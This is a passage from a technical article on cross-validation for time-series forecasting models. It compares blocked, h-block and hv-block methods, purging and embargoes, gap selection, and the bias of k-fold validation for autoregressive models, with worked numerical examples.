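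Tests at several split dates provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian Coast Guard ship, points out that each growing training window contains the earlier ones, so the error estimates are not independent. In one of its tests, the study instead divided the record into three separate blocks, trained on the first 90 percent of each and tested on the rest. The differences between blocks show how results vary between voyages or seasons. But each model trains on only 30 percent of the record, and the three tests together cover only 10 percent.

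### Reducing the noise without training on the future

Staněk's working paper *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity* (CERGE-EI, 2021) shows how to make time-ordered estimates more precise by using the model's errors on its own training data. Forecasters normally ignore these errors because they are too low.

The method works because a large shock in a test month raises both the forecast error for that month and, once the window moves forward to include that month, its training error. The training error therefore helps show whether the test month was unusually hard to predict.

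To use this information without bringing in the downward bias of training errors, Staněk takes differences between them. If the series is stationary and all windows have the same length, the training error at a given position in the window has the same expected value wherever the window lies. The difference between two such errors has an expected value of zero. Let U be the ordinary average of the test errors and D a difference of this kind. The new estimate is

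U + λ·D

Adding λ·D to U leaves the expected value unchanged for any fixed λ. If U and D have correlation r, the best λ reduces the variance to (1 − r²) times that of U. When r is 0.8, the variance falls by 64 percent. D is usually positively correlated with U, so the best λ is usually negative.

The full method combines many such differences. In Staněk's illustration with 20 observations, a first-order autoregression trains on observations 1 to 16 and forecasts the last four. The ordinary estimate gives each of the four test errors a weight of 0.25. Staněk also fits the model to observations 5 to 20 and gives its training errors on the last four observations a weight of −0.197 each. To keep the expected value unchanged, he adds 0.197 times the first model's training errors on observations 13 to 16, which have the same positions in their window. He then offsets part of the weight on those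 observations in the same way, and so on back to the start of the series. The weights on each of the 20 observations add up to between 0.048 and 0.053, about one twentieth, so the noise averages out over the whole series instead of over four observations.

Staněk proved that, for a stationary series, the best weights give the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted sum of these training and test errors. Finding those weights requires knowing how all the errors vary together. In practice, he assumes that only errors on the same observation are correlated, and that the correlation weakens as the two training windows move apart. If these assumptions are wrong, the method loses some precision, but he argues that it remains unbiased. The proof covers only weights fixed in advance, and estimating them from the same errors could introduce a small bias.

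In his simulations of a first-order autoregression with φ at 0.9, the variance fell to about 0.4 times its usual value when a third of the data was used for testing, and to about 0.1 times when a tenth was. The practical version achieved more than 90 percent of the possible reduction in most settings. The estimate is still biased, because it describes a model fitted to the shorter training window. But the lower variance lets a forecaster use a small test set and train on most of the series, which reduces that bias.

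The gains on real data were smaller. Staněk used 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition and two automatic methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which combines past values and past shocks. He estimated each method's one-step error and compared it with the error on a later segment with the same number of test points. The mean squared difference between the two fell by 13.0 percent for exponential smoothing and 10.6 percent for ARIMA.

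Part of the miss comes from noise in the later segment, which no estimate can remove. If that noise makes up half of the mean squared miss, the variance reductions in the simulations would have cut the total by 30 to 45 percent. Non-stationarity probably explains much of the shortfall, since 90 percent of the series had a trend and 39 percent were seasonal. The method also helped little in choosing between the two models, picking the better one for 56.1 percent of series, against 55.8 percent for the ordinary estimate.

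The benefit shrank further at longer horizons. For forecasts up to six steps ahead, Staněk reports reductions of 3.2 percent for exponential smoothing and 1.4 percent for ARIMA.

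## The case for contiguous blocks with gaps

One compromise between time-ordered testing and k-fold uses every row for testing, as k-fold does, but usually keeps the test rows together in unbroken stretches of time and drops the training rows nearest to them. The model can still train on data from after the test rows.

Contiguous blocks with gaps limit the overlap between training and test data. In a lag table with five lags, each row contains six consecutive values of the series, so any two rows up to five steps apart share at least one value. If a forecaster shuffles the rows into ten folds, about 99 percent of test rows have a training row right next to them. If the folds are unbroken blocks of 20 rows, only the five rows at each end of a block share values with the training data, and dropping five training rows on each side removes that overlap. The overlap matters most when the model's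 errors are correlated.

### Blocked cross-validation

Schnaubelt traces the idea of testing on unbroken parts of a series to Snijders's *On Cross-Validation for Predictor Evaluation in Time Series* (1988). Snijders used cross-validation to estimate one-step squared errors and to choose between families of forecasting models.

With 200 rows and ten folds, the blocks are rows 1 to 20, 21 to 40 and so on. To test on rows 81 to 100, the forecaster fits the model to rows 1 to 80 and 101 to 200. A gap of five rows on each side reduces the training set to rows 1 to 75 and 106 to 200, which is 170 rows. The first and last blocks need a gap on only one side, so testing on either leaves 175 training rows.

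The gap can also come from the test block, as in Schnaubelt's definition of the test set. Each fold then trains on 180 rows but tests on only ten, so half the series is never used for testing. For a small model, keeping ten more training rows isn't worth losing much of k-fold's precision.

### h-block cross-validation and its correction

Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994. The method tests on one row at a time and drops the h rows on either side from the training data. With 200 rows and a gap of five, most fits use 189 training rows, but the forecaster must fit the model 200 times. For least-squares models, *Feasible Cross-Validatory Model Selection for General Stationary Processes (replication data)* describes a shortcut that gives identical results. With the shortcut, doubling the length of the series doubles the calculation instead of quadrupling it.

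Burman and his co-authors proposed making h a fixed fraction of the series. If the fraction is a quarter, h is 50 and half of the fits use only 99 of the 200 rows. The models are then less accurate than one fitted to the whole series, so the estimate is too high. To compensate, the researchers added a correction:

corrected error = h-block error + A − B

A is the error of a model fitted to all the rows, measured on those same rows. B is the average error of the reduced models, also measured on all the rows.

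The earlier example of a regression with five coefficients, independent rows and a shock variance of 1 shows how this works. For the fits that use 99 rows, the h-block error averages 1 + 5/99, or 1.051, and B averages 1.001. A averages 0.975, because a model fits its own training data too well. The corrected estimate is

1.051 + 0.975 − 1.001 = 1.025

This is the expected error of a model fitted to all 200 rows. The terms cancel at any training size because the extra error of a linear regression is inversely proportional to the number of training rows. A neural network's extra error may not follow that rule, so the correction may leave some bias.

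### hv-block cross-validation

Racine (2000) objected in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* that h-block cross-validation does not reliably choose the right model, however long the series is. He built on Shao's 1993 result that leave-one-out cross-validation tends to choose models with too many inputs.

To see why, compare a correct model with one that has an extra, useless input. Suppose the rows are independent and the forecaster averages the test error over every possible way of choosing m training rows out of n. In a long series, the larger model wins whenever

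z² > 1 + n/m

where z is a standard normal variable that measures how strongly the useless input happens to correlate with the target. In leave-one-out cross-validation, m is almost equal to n, so the threshold is about 2 and the larger model wins 16 percent of the time. More data do not help, because n and m grow together. If the model trains on only a quarter of the rows, the threshold rises to 5 and the larger model wins 2.5 percent of the time. For this probability to fall to zero, the training set must become an ever smaller fraction of the series, even as it grows in absolute size.

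Racine therefore replaced the single test row with a block of 2v + 1 rows, keeping the gap of h on each side. The block moves forward one row at a time, which gives n − 2v tests, and the estimate is the average of their errors. Setting v to zero gives h-block again. To make the method choose the right model as n grows, he required the test block to grow faster than the training set.

In a series of 200 rows with a gap of five, setting v to 70 gives test blocks of 141 rows and leaves about 50 rows for training. There are 60 such blocks, and all of them contain rows 60 to 141, so no model trains on the middle of the series. For a model with five coefficients, the expected error at this training size is about 1.10, compared with 1.025 when the model is fitted to the full series. Smaller test blocks are better for a forecaster who wants to report the error rather than choose a model.

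Racine presented the method as consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the model with the best predictive ability approaches 1 as the series grows. But Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, found a mistake in the argument. Racine relied on Shao's proof, which requires every pair of rows to appear together in the same number of test sets. In a series of ten rows with v equal to 2, rows 5 and 6 share four test blocks, rows 1 and 2 share one, and rows 1 and 10 share none. Zheng checked 64 later papers that cited Racine and found that ten repeated the mistake and none of the others pointed it out.

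Zheng showed that the consistency of hv-block was still unproved, not that the method fails. In Racine's simulations, it outperformed h-block and ordinary cross-validation when the series was long. The argument for larger test sets still applies, but using overlapping contiguous blocks to obtain them has less theoretical support.

### The cost in training data

A forecaster can also keep shuffled folds and drop every training row that lies too close to any test row. With ten folds and a gap of five, a row stays in the training set only if neither it nor any of the five rows on each side is in the test fold. That makes 11 rows, each with a 90 percent chance of being outside the fold, so the probability is about

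0.9¹¹ = 0.31

and only about 63 of the 200 rows remain.

| Procedure, 200 rows | Gap | Fits | Test rows per fit | Training rows per fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or blocked tenfold | none | 10 | 20 | 180 |
| Blocked tenfold | 5 | 10 | 20 | 170 |
| Shuffled tenfold, neighbours removed | 5 | 10 | 20 | about 63 |
| h-block | 5 | 200 | 1 | 189 |
| hv-block, v = 10 | 5 | 180 | 21 | 169 |
| hv-block, v = 70 | 5 | 60 | 141 | 49 |

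*Training rows for the methods with a gap are for test sets away from the ends of the series, except in the shuffled procedure, where the figure is an average.*

Losing rows raises the error estimate. With five coefficients, the expected error is 1.029 for blocked folds with a gap and 1.079 for shuffled folds with neighbours removed, compared with the target of 1.025. With 20 coefficients, the shuffled procedure overstates the error by at least 0.2, which is twice the standard error of k-fold in the earlier example.

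Longer lags soon make the shuffled procedure impossible. In the 2012 experiment by Bergmeir and Benítez, five-fold cross-validation had about 800 rows. With shuffling, a gap of ten would have left about seven rows for training, so they omitted this procedure for the series with 10 to 30 lags. Blocked five-fold cross-validation with the same gap would have kept about 620.

Some statisticians prefer to keep all the rows and adjust the result. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* gives a criterion for when ordinary k-fold is suitable for correlated data, and a bias correction for many cases where it is not. This avoids losing training data, but the forecaster has to know or estimate how the observations are correlated.

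### Purging and embargoes in finance

Financial forecasters often predict an outcome that takes several days to unfold, such as whether a price will be higher in five days. Rows from neighbouring days then have overlapping outcome periods. In *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, López de Prado (2017) recommends purging, which means removing every training row whose outcome period overlaps that of a test row.

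Suppose the test block is again rows 81 to 100, and the outcome for row t depends on the prices from day t to day t + 5. The outcomes for rows 76 and 81 both use the price on day 81, so row 76 must be removed from the training set. The outcome for row 100 uses prices up to day 105, so it overlaps with the outcomes for rows 101 to 105. Purging therefore removes rows 76 to 80 and 101 to 105, five on each side.

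López de Prado then drops a few more rows after the test block, because their inputs may still reflect prices from the test period. He calls this an embargo and suggests a length of about 1 percent of the series. Here that means rows 106 and 107, which leaves 168 training rows. He sees no need for one before the test block, because a forecaster at the start of the test would already know any outcome complete by then.

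The h-block method drops rows on both sides of the test block to make the training and test data nearly independent, whereas López de Prado removes only information that a real forecaster would lack. For a one-step forecast, his rule allows training right up to the test block, as a rolling-origin evaluation does.

The 1 percent rule is less well founded. It gives an embargo of 2 rows in a series of 200 and 50 rows in a series of 5,000, even though the distance over which values remain correlated does not depend on the length of the series. The rule may work for the long series common in finance, but the embargo it gives for a short monthly series could easily be too small.

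López de Prado also combines purging with more splits. In combinatorial purged cross-validation, the forecaster divides the series into N blocks and tests on every set of k blocks. Six blocks tested two at a time give 15 splits, and each block is in the test set five times. The forecaster can therefore assemble five sets of forecasts for the whole series and compare how an investment strategy would have performed under each.

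The spread between these five results shows how sensitive the strategy is to its training data. It does not fully measure uncertainty, because all five results use the same actual prices and come from similar models. For any one block, each of the five models trains on four other blocks, and any two models share three training blocks.

### Choosing the gap

Schnaubelt recommends a gap long enough that observations on either side of it are independent. In an autoregression the correlation never reaches zero, so the forecaster has to decide how much to tolerate. For a first-order autoregression with φ at 0.8, the correlation falls below 0.1 after 11 steps. With φ at 0.95, it takes 45 steps. In blocked tenfold cross-validation on 200 rows, a 45-row gap on each side of the test block would leave only 90 training rows for each of the four middle blocks.

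A smaller gap is enough if the aim is only to stop training and test rows from sharing values, including test targets. With p lags and a forecast h steps ahead, each row of the lag table spans h + p values, so the gap needs to be h + p − 1 rows. For one-step forecasts with five lags, this gives the gap of five used above. The remaining training rows are still correlated with the test rows.

The theory gives little practical guidance on how long the gap should be. Zheng notes that some researchers required the gap to shrink to a negligible fraction of the series as the series grows, while Burman and his co-authors wanted it to be a fixed fraction below one half. Either condition allows almost any gap in a series of 200 rows.

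Ecologists face the same choice with measurements taken at neighbouring places, and they call the gap a buffer. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, simulated species on a grid where the model's errors were correlated up to a distance of about ten cells. A buffer that wide was enough when they tested one cell at a time, but blocks without a buffer had to be substantially wider than that.

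A gap is useful in a time series for the same geometric reason. If correlation extends over ten steps, every row in a test block of 20 lies within ten steps of a training row. A block of 100 still has 20 such rows, but a gap of ten steps on each side leaves none, whatever the block's size.

Roberts and colleagues suggest using the range of correlation in the model's errors as the minimum gap. They warn that a flexible model can remove this correlation from its errors by fitting it with an input that has no real connection to the target, so they also recommend checking the raw data. The two checks can give very different gaps. For example, a correct first-order autoregression with φ = 0.8 has uncorrelated errors, which implies no gap, while the raw series implies a gap of about ten steps.

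A forecaster can also try several gaps, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20 rows, and see how the error estimate changes. *H-block cross-validation*, a worked example with marine plankton samples from the North Atlantic, repeats the test with gaps from almost zero to 1,200 kilometres. In a time series with ten blocks, 200 rows and five coefficients, moving from no gap to a gap of 20 rows reduces the training set from 180 rows to 140. That reduction should raise the error by less than 1 percent. A much larger rise suggests that nearby training rows were making the estimate too low.

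The error estimate may never level off, however. In a study of Douglas fir habitats, Roberts and colleagues found almost no correlation in the model's errors beyond about 220 kilometres, yet accuracy kept falling as they moved the training and test sites further apart. They thought the conditions governing where the trees grow probably changed over such distances. Drift could have the same effect in a time series, so a larger gap can make the error estimate too high for a forecaster who only needs to predict the next few steps.

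If the correlation extends over more than half the series, no arrangement of blocks can make the training and test data independent. With φ at 0.99, values 100 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.37, so a series of 200 observations is too short for the method to work as intended.

### When blocks force the model to extrapolate

A held-out block may contain conditions that occur nowhere else in the series. A model trained on the remaining rows then has to extrapolate to those conditions, though the final model, fitted to all the data, would not have to. Roberts and colleagues warn that this can make the error estimate too high.

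Suppose a forecaster has one year of daily electricity demand and uses temperature as an input. Demand rises by two units for each degree that the temperature falls. One of ten blocks contains all the days below freezing, with temperatures spread evenly between −8 and 0 degrees. When that block is held out, a decision tree, which predicts the average of similar training cases, cannot extend the trend below the coldest temperature in its training data. It therefore predicts roughly the demand at freezing point for the whole block, which adds about 85 to the block's average squared error. If the normal squared error is 25, the average over all ten blocks is 33.5, which overstates the error of forecasting another winter with similar temperatures by 34 percent.

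A linear regression would avoid most of this error because the relation in the example is linear. Blocked cross-validation can therefore favour a simple model over a flexible one that would forecast just as well after training on the full year.

Roberts and colleagues suggest keeping blocks no larger than necessary and spreading several small blocks across each fold, so that every fold contains a similar range of conditions. In a time series, more blocks require more gaps, which leave fewer rows for training. With ten folds of 20 rows and a gap of five rows on each side of a block, one block per fold leaves 170 training rows. Two blocks of ten leave 160, and four blocks of five leave 140. If each fold tests on every tenth row, the gaps remove almost all the training data.

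Testing extrapolation is useful when the future will differ from the past. A forecaster who expects unusually cold winters can hold out the coldest period to see how well the model predicts it. Roberts and colleagues recommend looking at the error for each such period separately, because an average over all the blocks would combine it with errors from easier periods.

### Later data in the training set

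A gap removes only the later rows closest to the test block. In blocked tenfold cross-validation, on average, half the training rows come after the test block, and only the last block has training data entirely from the past. Training on later rows may do little harm if the series is stationary and the model uses only lags.

It matters more for a model that uses the date as an input, because such a model can interpolate across the missing stretch. In the earlier sales example, shocks have variance 1 and the underlying level moves each month by a step with variance 0.05. Suppose the test block is 20 months long with a five-month gap on each side, and the model is given the exact level in the nearest training month at either end. If it draws a straight line between the two levels, its average squared error is 1.33. A forecaster who knows only the earlier level would have an error of 1.78 for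 the same months.

The blocked estimate is therefore 25 percent too low, and a wider gap increases the shortfall. With a gap of 20 months on each side, the error is 1.74 with interpolation, 31 percent below the 2.53 without it.

López de Prado rejects the general claim that training on later data makes tests too optimistic. If it did, he argues, tests run backwards through time would systematically give better results than tests run forwards, and they do not. He gives no figures for this comparison. The comparison also would not reveal the problem in the sales example, because a forecast made backwards from a later level has the same expected error as one made forwards, 1.78. The error falls to 1.33 only when the model has training data on both sides of the test block, as it does in eight of the ten folds.

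## Is k-fold unbiased for autoregressive models?

A purely autoregressive model uses only lags, so it cannot interpolate across a held-out block the way a model that takes the date as an input can. The 2018 defence of shuffled k-fold by Bergmeir and colleagues depends on this restriction to lags. The argument goes back to *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions* (Burman and Nolan, 1992), which held that cross-validation works "unaltered" when observations have a martingale-like structure.

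Martingale difference errors have an expected value of zero given everything that came before, but they need not be independent. For example, in a series that alternates between calm and turbulent periods, a large error makes another large error more likely, but its sign is still unpredictable.

Burman and Nolan studied a stationary Markov process, in which the next value depends only on the current one. They showed that when cross-validation is used to choose a prediction function from a set of splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces), the choice is optimal as the length of the series approaches infinity. Their result does not show how large the bias is in a series of 100 or 200 values.

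### The argument for k-fold

Each row of the lag table has the form

y(t) = g(x(t)) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the lags in row t, g is the best possible prediction, and e(t) is the remaining error. The argument holds only if the series is stationary, the model uses only lags as inputs, and there are enough lags to leave the errors uncorrelated. In a stationary series, a row from the middle is as typical as the next row will be.

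Suppose a forecaster fits a model ĝ without row t and then tests it on that row. The squared test error has three parts:

e(t)² + [ĝ(x(t)) − g(x(t))]² − 2·e(t)·[ĝ(x(t)) − g(x(t))]

The first part is noise that no model can predict, with an average of σ². The second is the estimation error, which comes from fitting the model to limited data. The third is the cross term, which averages zero in a real forecast because the fitted model and its inputs both come from data that precede the noise.

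In k-fold, ĝ also depends on later rows, so the cross term might not average zero. If it does average zero, a test in the middle of the series has nearly the same expected error as a real forecast from a model trained on the same number of rows. In Lusompa's reading, Burman and Nolan assume that the cross term averages zero, and Bergmeir and colleagues assume that it approximately does. Both papers then analyse the estimation error and show that martingale difference errors do not inflate its variance the way correlated errors can.

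### Why a repeated value can be harmless

In the twelve-value example, a shuffled split can test on row 6 while training on rows 7 and 8, which contain row 6's target value as an input.

In a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9 and a series variance of 1, the best forecast of a missing value from past values has an expected squared error of 0.19. An estimate that also used the value immediately after the missing one could reduce this to 0.105.

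When an autoregressive model predicts row 6, its only inputs are the values at times 4 and 5, so later rows can affect the prediction only by changing the model's coefficients. With a single lag and no intercept, row 7 contributes y(6)·e(7) to the error in the fitted slope. Because the expected value of e(7) is zero whatever happened at time 6, a large shock at time 6 does not, on average, pull the slope towards a value that would fit row 6 better.

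Hewamalage and colleagues make the same point in terms of missing data. K-fold appears to test how well a model fills gaps in a series. This is usually easier than forecasting, but the two tasks are equivalent for a well-fitted autoregression, because the prediction for one set of lags uses no information from the errors in other rows.

### Too many lags and too few

A model with too many lags still satisfies the condition. If the series depends on two lags and the model has five, the model can represent the correct function with the three extra coefficients equal to zero, and that function's errors are just the shocks. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that k-fold is usable for overfitted autoregressions that are not otherwise badly misspecified. Such a model forecasts less accurately than a smaller one, and k-fold measures the difference correctly.

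A model with too few lags leaves part of the pattern in its errors. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes this as a regression with only a "projection interpretation". The fitted line is the best available from the inputs, and its errors are uncorrelated with those inputs, but earlier errors still help predict later ones. Standard cross-validation then fails because the error in the test row is correlated with errors in the training rows.

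An extreme case is predicting a series by its sample mean, which amounts to an autoregression with no lags. For example, the series might be 200 values from a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9 and variance 1.

| Test or forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.92 |
| Shuffled five-fold | 0.92 |
| Blocked five-fold, no gap | 1.06 |
| Rolling-origin evaluation over the last 100 values | 1.00 |
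| Real forecast of the next value | 1.00 |
| Real forecast of a value far in the future | 1.09 |

When a mean is used as a forecast, its expected squared error is the variance of the target, plus the variance of the mean, minus twice the covariance between them. For a distant value the covariance is practically zero, so the error is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. The next value is correlated with the last few values in the mean, which reduces the error by 0.09, to 1.00.

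In leave-one-out cross-validation, the average test value is correlated with values on both sides. The earlier values reduce the error by 0.086, much as they would in a real forecast. The later values, which a real forecaster would not have, reduce it by another 0.086, and this is why the leave-one-out estimate is 8 percent below the next-step error. Blocked five-fold overestimates the next-step error because it removes most of the covariance on both sides, including the part that a forecaster could use.

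Leaving out one lag usually does much less damage. Suppose the series follows

y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + 0.3·y(t−2) + ε(t)

and the forecaster fits an intercept and only the first lag. With 200 rows, leave-one-out is too low by about 0.9 percent. The omitted lag raises the model's true error by about 10 percent, so k-fold would still show that the smaller model is worse.

### The residual check

Since the argument depends on uncorrelated errors, a forecaster should check for correlation before trusting the k-fold estimate. The usual tool is the Ljung-Box test, which combines the autocorrelations of the residuals at several lags into one statistic. *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* (2014), a post on Hyndman's website, gives the formula

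Q = T(T + 2) · Σ r(k)² / (T − k)

where r(k) is the autocorrelation of the residuals k steps apart and the sum runs from 1 to the number of lags tested. If the residuals are pure noise, Q follows approximately a chi-squared distribution. With 24 lags and no adjustment for fitted coefficients, a value above 36.4 is significant at the 5 percent level. In the sample-mean example, a first autocorrelation of 0.9 alone would contribute about 164.

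CVar, the k-fold function in Hyndman's forecasting software, fits a neural network autoregression and includes this test. In the function's documentation, Caceres and Hyndman warn that a significant result means the model is underfitting. The k-fold error may then be too low, and they advise against using it. The function uses ten folds and 24 lags by default, though they suggest 20 lags for yearly data. It can choose the folds at random or as blocks.

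Their worked example uses yearly counts of trapped lynx from 1821 to 1934. Five-fold cross-validation of a model with 11 lags gives a root mean squared error of 962, with a standard deviation of 342 between folds. The model passes the Ljung-Box test, with a p-value of 0.45.

Passing the test is weak evidence in a series this short. The first 11 values lack a complete set of lags, which leaves 103 residuals. If only neighbouring residuals were correlated, a test with 24 lags would miss the correlation more than half the time unless the autocorrelation was at least about 0.35.

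The number of lags in the test also matters, and according to the 2014 post, forecasters have very little practical advice on choosing it. In the example with one missing lag, nearly all the remaining autocorrelation is at the first two lags. A test of two lags would detect the problem in about 95 percent of samples, but a test of 24 lags would detect it in only about 75 percent, because the extra autocorrelations are mostly noise.

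Hewamalage and colleagues add that correlated residuals are a reason to improve the model anyway, since they mean the model does not capture all the available information. Adding lags until the correlation disappears gives a better model and a more trustworthy k-fold estimate. They limit this advice to series that are stationary or have been made stationary by a transformation.

### Lusompa's objection

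Lusompa (2025) published his reply as a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper in November 2025 and updated it in December. He accepts that the cross term averages zero when the rows are independent and the errors have mean zero given the inputs, but denies that martingale difference errors are enough in a time series.

His counterexample is a stationary first-order autoregression, fitted with the correct single lag and tested by leave-one-out. The prediction for row t is the lag multiplied by a slope, so the cross term depends on

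E[ y(t−1) · b̂ · e(t) ]

where b̂ is the slope fitted without row t. The shock e(t) carries over into all the later values used to calculate b̂. The martingale condition fixes the expected value of e(t) given the past, but b̂ also depends on the future. The three factors are therefore dependent, and the condition does not force the expected value of their product to be zero.

The cross term is exactly zero only for the last row, because there are no later rows and its prediction depends entirely on the past. In rolling-origin evaluation, every test prediction depends only on the past, so the cross term is always zero.

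Lusompa compares the bias to a long-known one in the coefficient estimates. In a short series, least squares tends to underestimate a positive φ, even when the model is correct. Both biases would disappear if the errors had an expected value of zero given all past and future inputs, but a model with lags cannot meet that condition because today's error is part of tomorrow's input.

The bias generally disappears in long series because the fitted slope settles at a constant, and a constant multiplied by y(t−1)·e(t) has an expected value of zero. He is concerned about finite samples, where the bias can differ between candidate models and change their ranking, and he suggests block methods as a possible remedy. But the note contains no simulation or estimate of the bias, so it shows only that the cross term is generally not zero.

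### The size of the cross term

The calculation that follows comes from none of these papers, though it starts from an expansion similar to one in Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*. Take a model with one lag and no intercept, and write x(t) for the lag. The error in the slope fitted without row t is

b̂ − φ = Σ x(s)e(s) / Σ x(s)²

where both sums run over every row s except t. Let

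C = E[ x(t)e(t) · (b̂ − φ) ]

This enters the expected squared error as −2C, so a positive C makes the k-fold estimate too low.

The denominator is close to T·q, where q is the average squared input. Replacing it with that constant gives the largest part of C:

C ≈ (1/(T·q)) · Σ E[ x(t)e(t) · x(s)e(s) ]

The sum adds the serial covariances of the product of input and error. Rows far from t contribute almost nothing, so the sum stays bounded as the series grows, and this part of C is of order 1/T. Underfitted models have a bias of this order.

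With martingale difference errors, every term in the sum is zero. If s comes before t, then x(t), x(s) and e(s) all precede e(t), whose expected value given them is zero. If s comes after t, the same reasoning applies with s and t swapped. The part of order 1/T is therefore zero, even though the errors may be dependent in other ways.

The remaining bias comes from the denominator, which is not exactly T·q. Write it as T·q·(1 + d), where d is the average over the training rows of x(r)²/q − 1. Expanding the fraction gives

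1/(1 + d) = 1 − d + d² − …

The term in d adds a second sum over rows and another factor of 1/T:

−(1/(T²·q)) · Σ Σ E[ x(t)e(t) · x(s)e(s) · (x(r)²/q − 1) ]

The expected values in this double sum matter only when s and r are both close to t. If either row is far from the others, its factor averages zero whatever their values, and if s and r are close together but far from t, x(t)e(t) averages zero. The double sum is therefore bounded, and the whole term is of order 1/T². The term in d² has three sums and a factor of 1/T³, but about T of its combinations matter, because one deviation can pair with row t while the other pairs with a distant row s. It is therefore also of order 1/T², and later terms are smaller. These results require the dependence between distant rows to fade quickly and the values to have finite higher moments. Models with several lags give the same orders, with matrices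 in place of q and d.

A large shock in the test row makes the inputs of the next rows larger, and least squares gives those rows more weight. The shock doesn't change the average direction in which they push the slope. The bias Lusompa describes comes from the change in weight, which is a second-order effect.

For a first-order autoregression with Gaussian shocks, the terms of order 1/T² can be added up exactly. They cancel if the model has no intercept. If it has one, leave-one-out is too low by about

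8φ / ((1 − φ)·T²)

as a fraction of the shock variance. With φ at 0.5, that is 0.02 percent for 200 values and 0.3 percent for 50. With φ at 0.9, it is 0.18 percent for 200 values and 2.9 percent for 50, although the last figure is rough because the correlation extends over so much of the series. The standard errors of k-fold calculated earlier are far larger, at about 10 percent for 200 test points and 20 percent for 50.

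Lusompa is right that the estimate is biased, but for this model the bias is too small to matter for reporting an error. His worry about rankings is slightly more justified. An unnecessary lag raises the expected error of a model fitted to 200 rows by about 0.5 percent, and the bias is about a third of that when φ is 0.9. Some of the bias probably affects both candidate models equally, and its size relative to the error added by the extra lag falls in proportion to 1/T.

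Hansen had reached a compatible result for one-step linear forecasts. He found that leave-one-out cross-validation is approximately unbiased when the errors are martingale differences, with a remainder of order at most 1/T^1.5. He described his proofs as sketches and wrote that one approximation needed more careful justification.

The expansion also shows that uncorrelated errors are not quite enough. Suppose the errors follow

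e(t) = u(t) + 0.5·u(t−1)·u(t−2)

where the u(t) are independent Gaussian shocks. These errors have no autocorrelation, so a Ljung-Box test would not reliably detect the pattern. But the second term is predictable from the past, and the covariance between x(t)e(t) and x(s)e(s) need not be zero. A bias of order 1/T can then remain in a model that passes the residual check.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

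Martingale difference errors are a realistic assumption only for one-step forecasts. If a forecaster predicts three steps ahead by regressing each value directly on the value three steps earlier, the errors of neighbouring forecasts share two shocks, even if the model is correct. With φ at 0.8, as in the earlier example, these errors have a correlation of 0.64.

By the same expansion, the leave-one-out estimate with 200 rows and an intercept is then about 3.3 percent too low. This bias is much larger than Lusompa's at one step, and adding lags does not remove it.

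The problem grows with the horizon and the number of coefficients. In Hansen's simple case, the inputs are independent of the errors, and each error is an equally weighted sum of h shocks, where h is the number of steps ahead. When the inputs change very slowly, the correct penalty for overfitting is h times the usual one, but leave-one-out implicitly applies only the usual one. With five coefficients, a four-step horizon and 200 rows, his formula implies that leave-one-out's penalty is too small by up to 15 percent of the error variance.

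Hansen removes the overlap between errors by dropping the h − 1 rows on each side of the test row. This gap is smaller than the h + p − 1 rows needed to stop training and test rows from sharing any values. The smaller gap is enough when the model is correct, because shared inputs then do no harm at order 1/T.

### Flexible models and short series

The calculation relies on an explicit formula for the least-squares slope. Neural networks and decision trees have no such formula, and Lusompa describes the 2018 proof as specific to vector autoregressions, which predict several series from one another's past values.

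A general bound exists, but it is too loose to help. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that the bias from later training data is at most

2M · β(δ)

where M is the largest possible loss, δ is the distance to the nearest later training row, and β(δ) measures the dependence between parts of the series that far apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a lag table of continuous measurements, neighbouring rows share values, so β(1) is 1. Under shuffling most test rows have a training row right after them, and the bound of 2M then rules out nothing.

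Li therefore replaces β with a coefficient specific to the learning algorithm, which is small when the algorithm cannot exploit the later data. The 2018 result can then be read as a case where this coefficient is small. This framing is helpful, but it comes close to restating the claim that k-fold is safe for such models. Li does not calculate the coefficient for a neural network or any other flexible model.

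A flexible model can also underfit when it includes all the right lags, because many machine learning methods shrink their coefficients to prevent overfitting. In the series with φ at 0.9 and variance 1, suppose a heavy penalty holds the slope at 0.6 and the forecaster fits only the intercept freely. With 200 rows, leave-one-out gives an expected error of 0.268, while the next-step error is 0.281, so the estimate is 4.5 percent too low. Neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.49, which the residual check would easily detect. The forecaster therefore has to run the check on the model fitted with its penalty, and cannot rely on including many lags.

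The expansion assumes many more rows than coefficients. Each network in the lynx example has 79 weights, and five-fold cross-validation leaves only about 82 complete rows to train it. With so few rows per weight, the linear calculation doesn't establish the order or sign of the remaining bias. The support for using k-fold there comes from experiments, such as the 2018 simulation.

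## How shuffled folds leak the future

In many models, rows close together in time also have similar inputs. A flexible model can then predict a test row from training rows before and after it, which is impossible in a real forecast. A purely autoregressive model gains little from training on later rows, because its inputs don't let it find the values around a test row.

### Filling in versus forecasting

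Take again a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.9 and a variance of 1. Anyone who knows the values just before and just after a missing one can estimate it best with

ŷ(t) = [φ / (1 + φ²)] · [y(t−1) + y(t+1)]

Each neighbour has a weight of 0.497, so the estimate is almost exactly their average. Its error variance is (1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²), or 0.105. A forecast h steps ahead can use only past values, and its error variance is 1 − φ²ʰ.

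In shuffled five-fold cross-validation of a long series, about 64 percent of test rows have both neighbours in the training set, 32 percent have one and 4 percent have neither. A model that best uses the nearest training value on each side therefore has an average squared error of 0.12.

| Task | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Fill in a value from both neighbours | 0.105 |
| Shuffled five-fold test of a model that fills in values | 0.12 |
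| Forecast one step ahead | 0.19 |
| Forecast three steps ahead | 0.47 |
| Forecast ten steps ahead | 0.88 |

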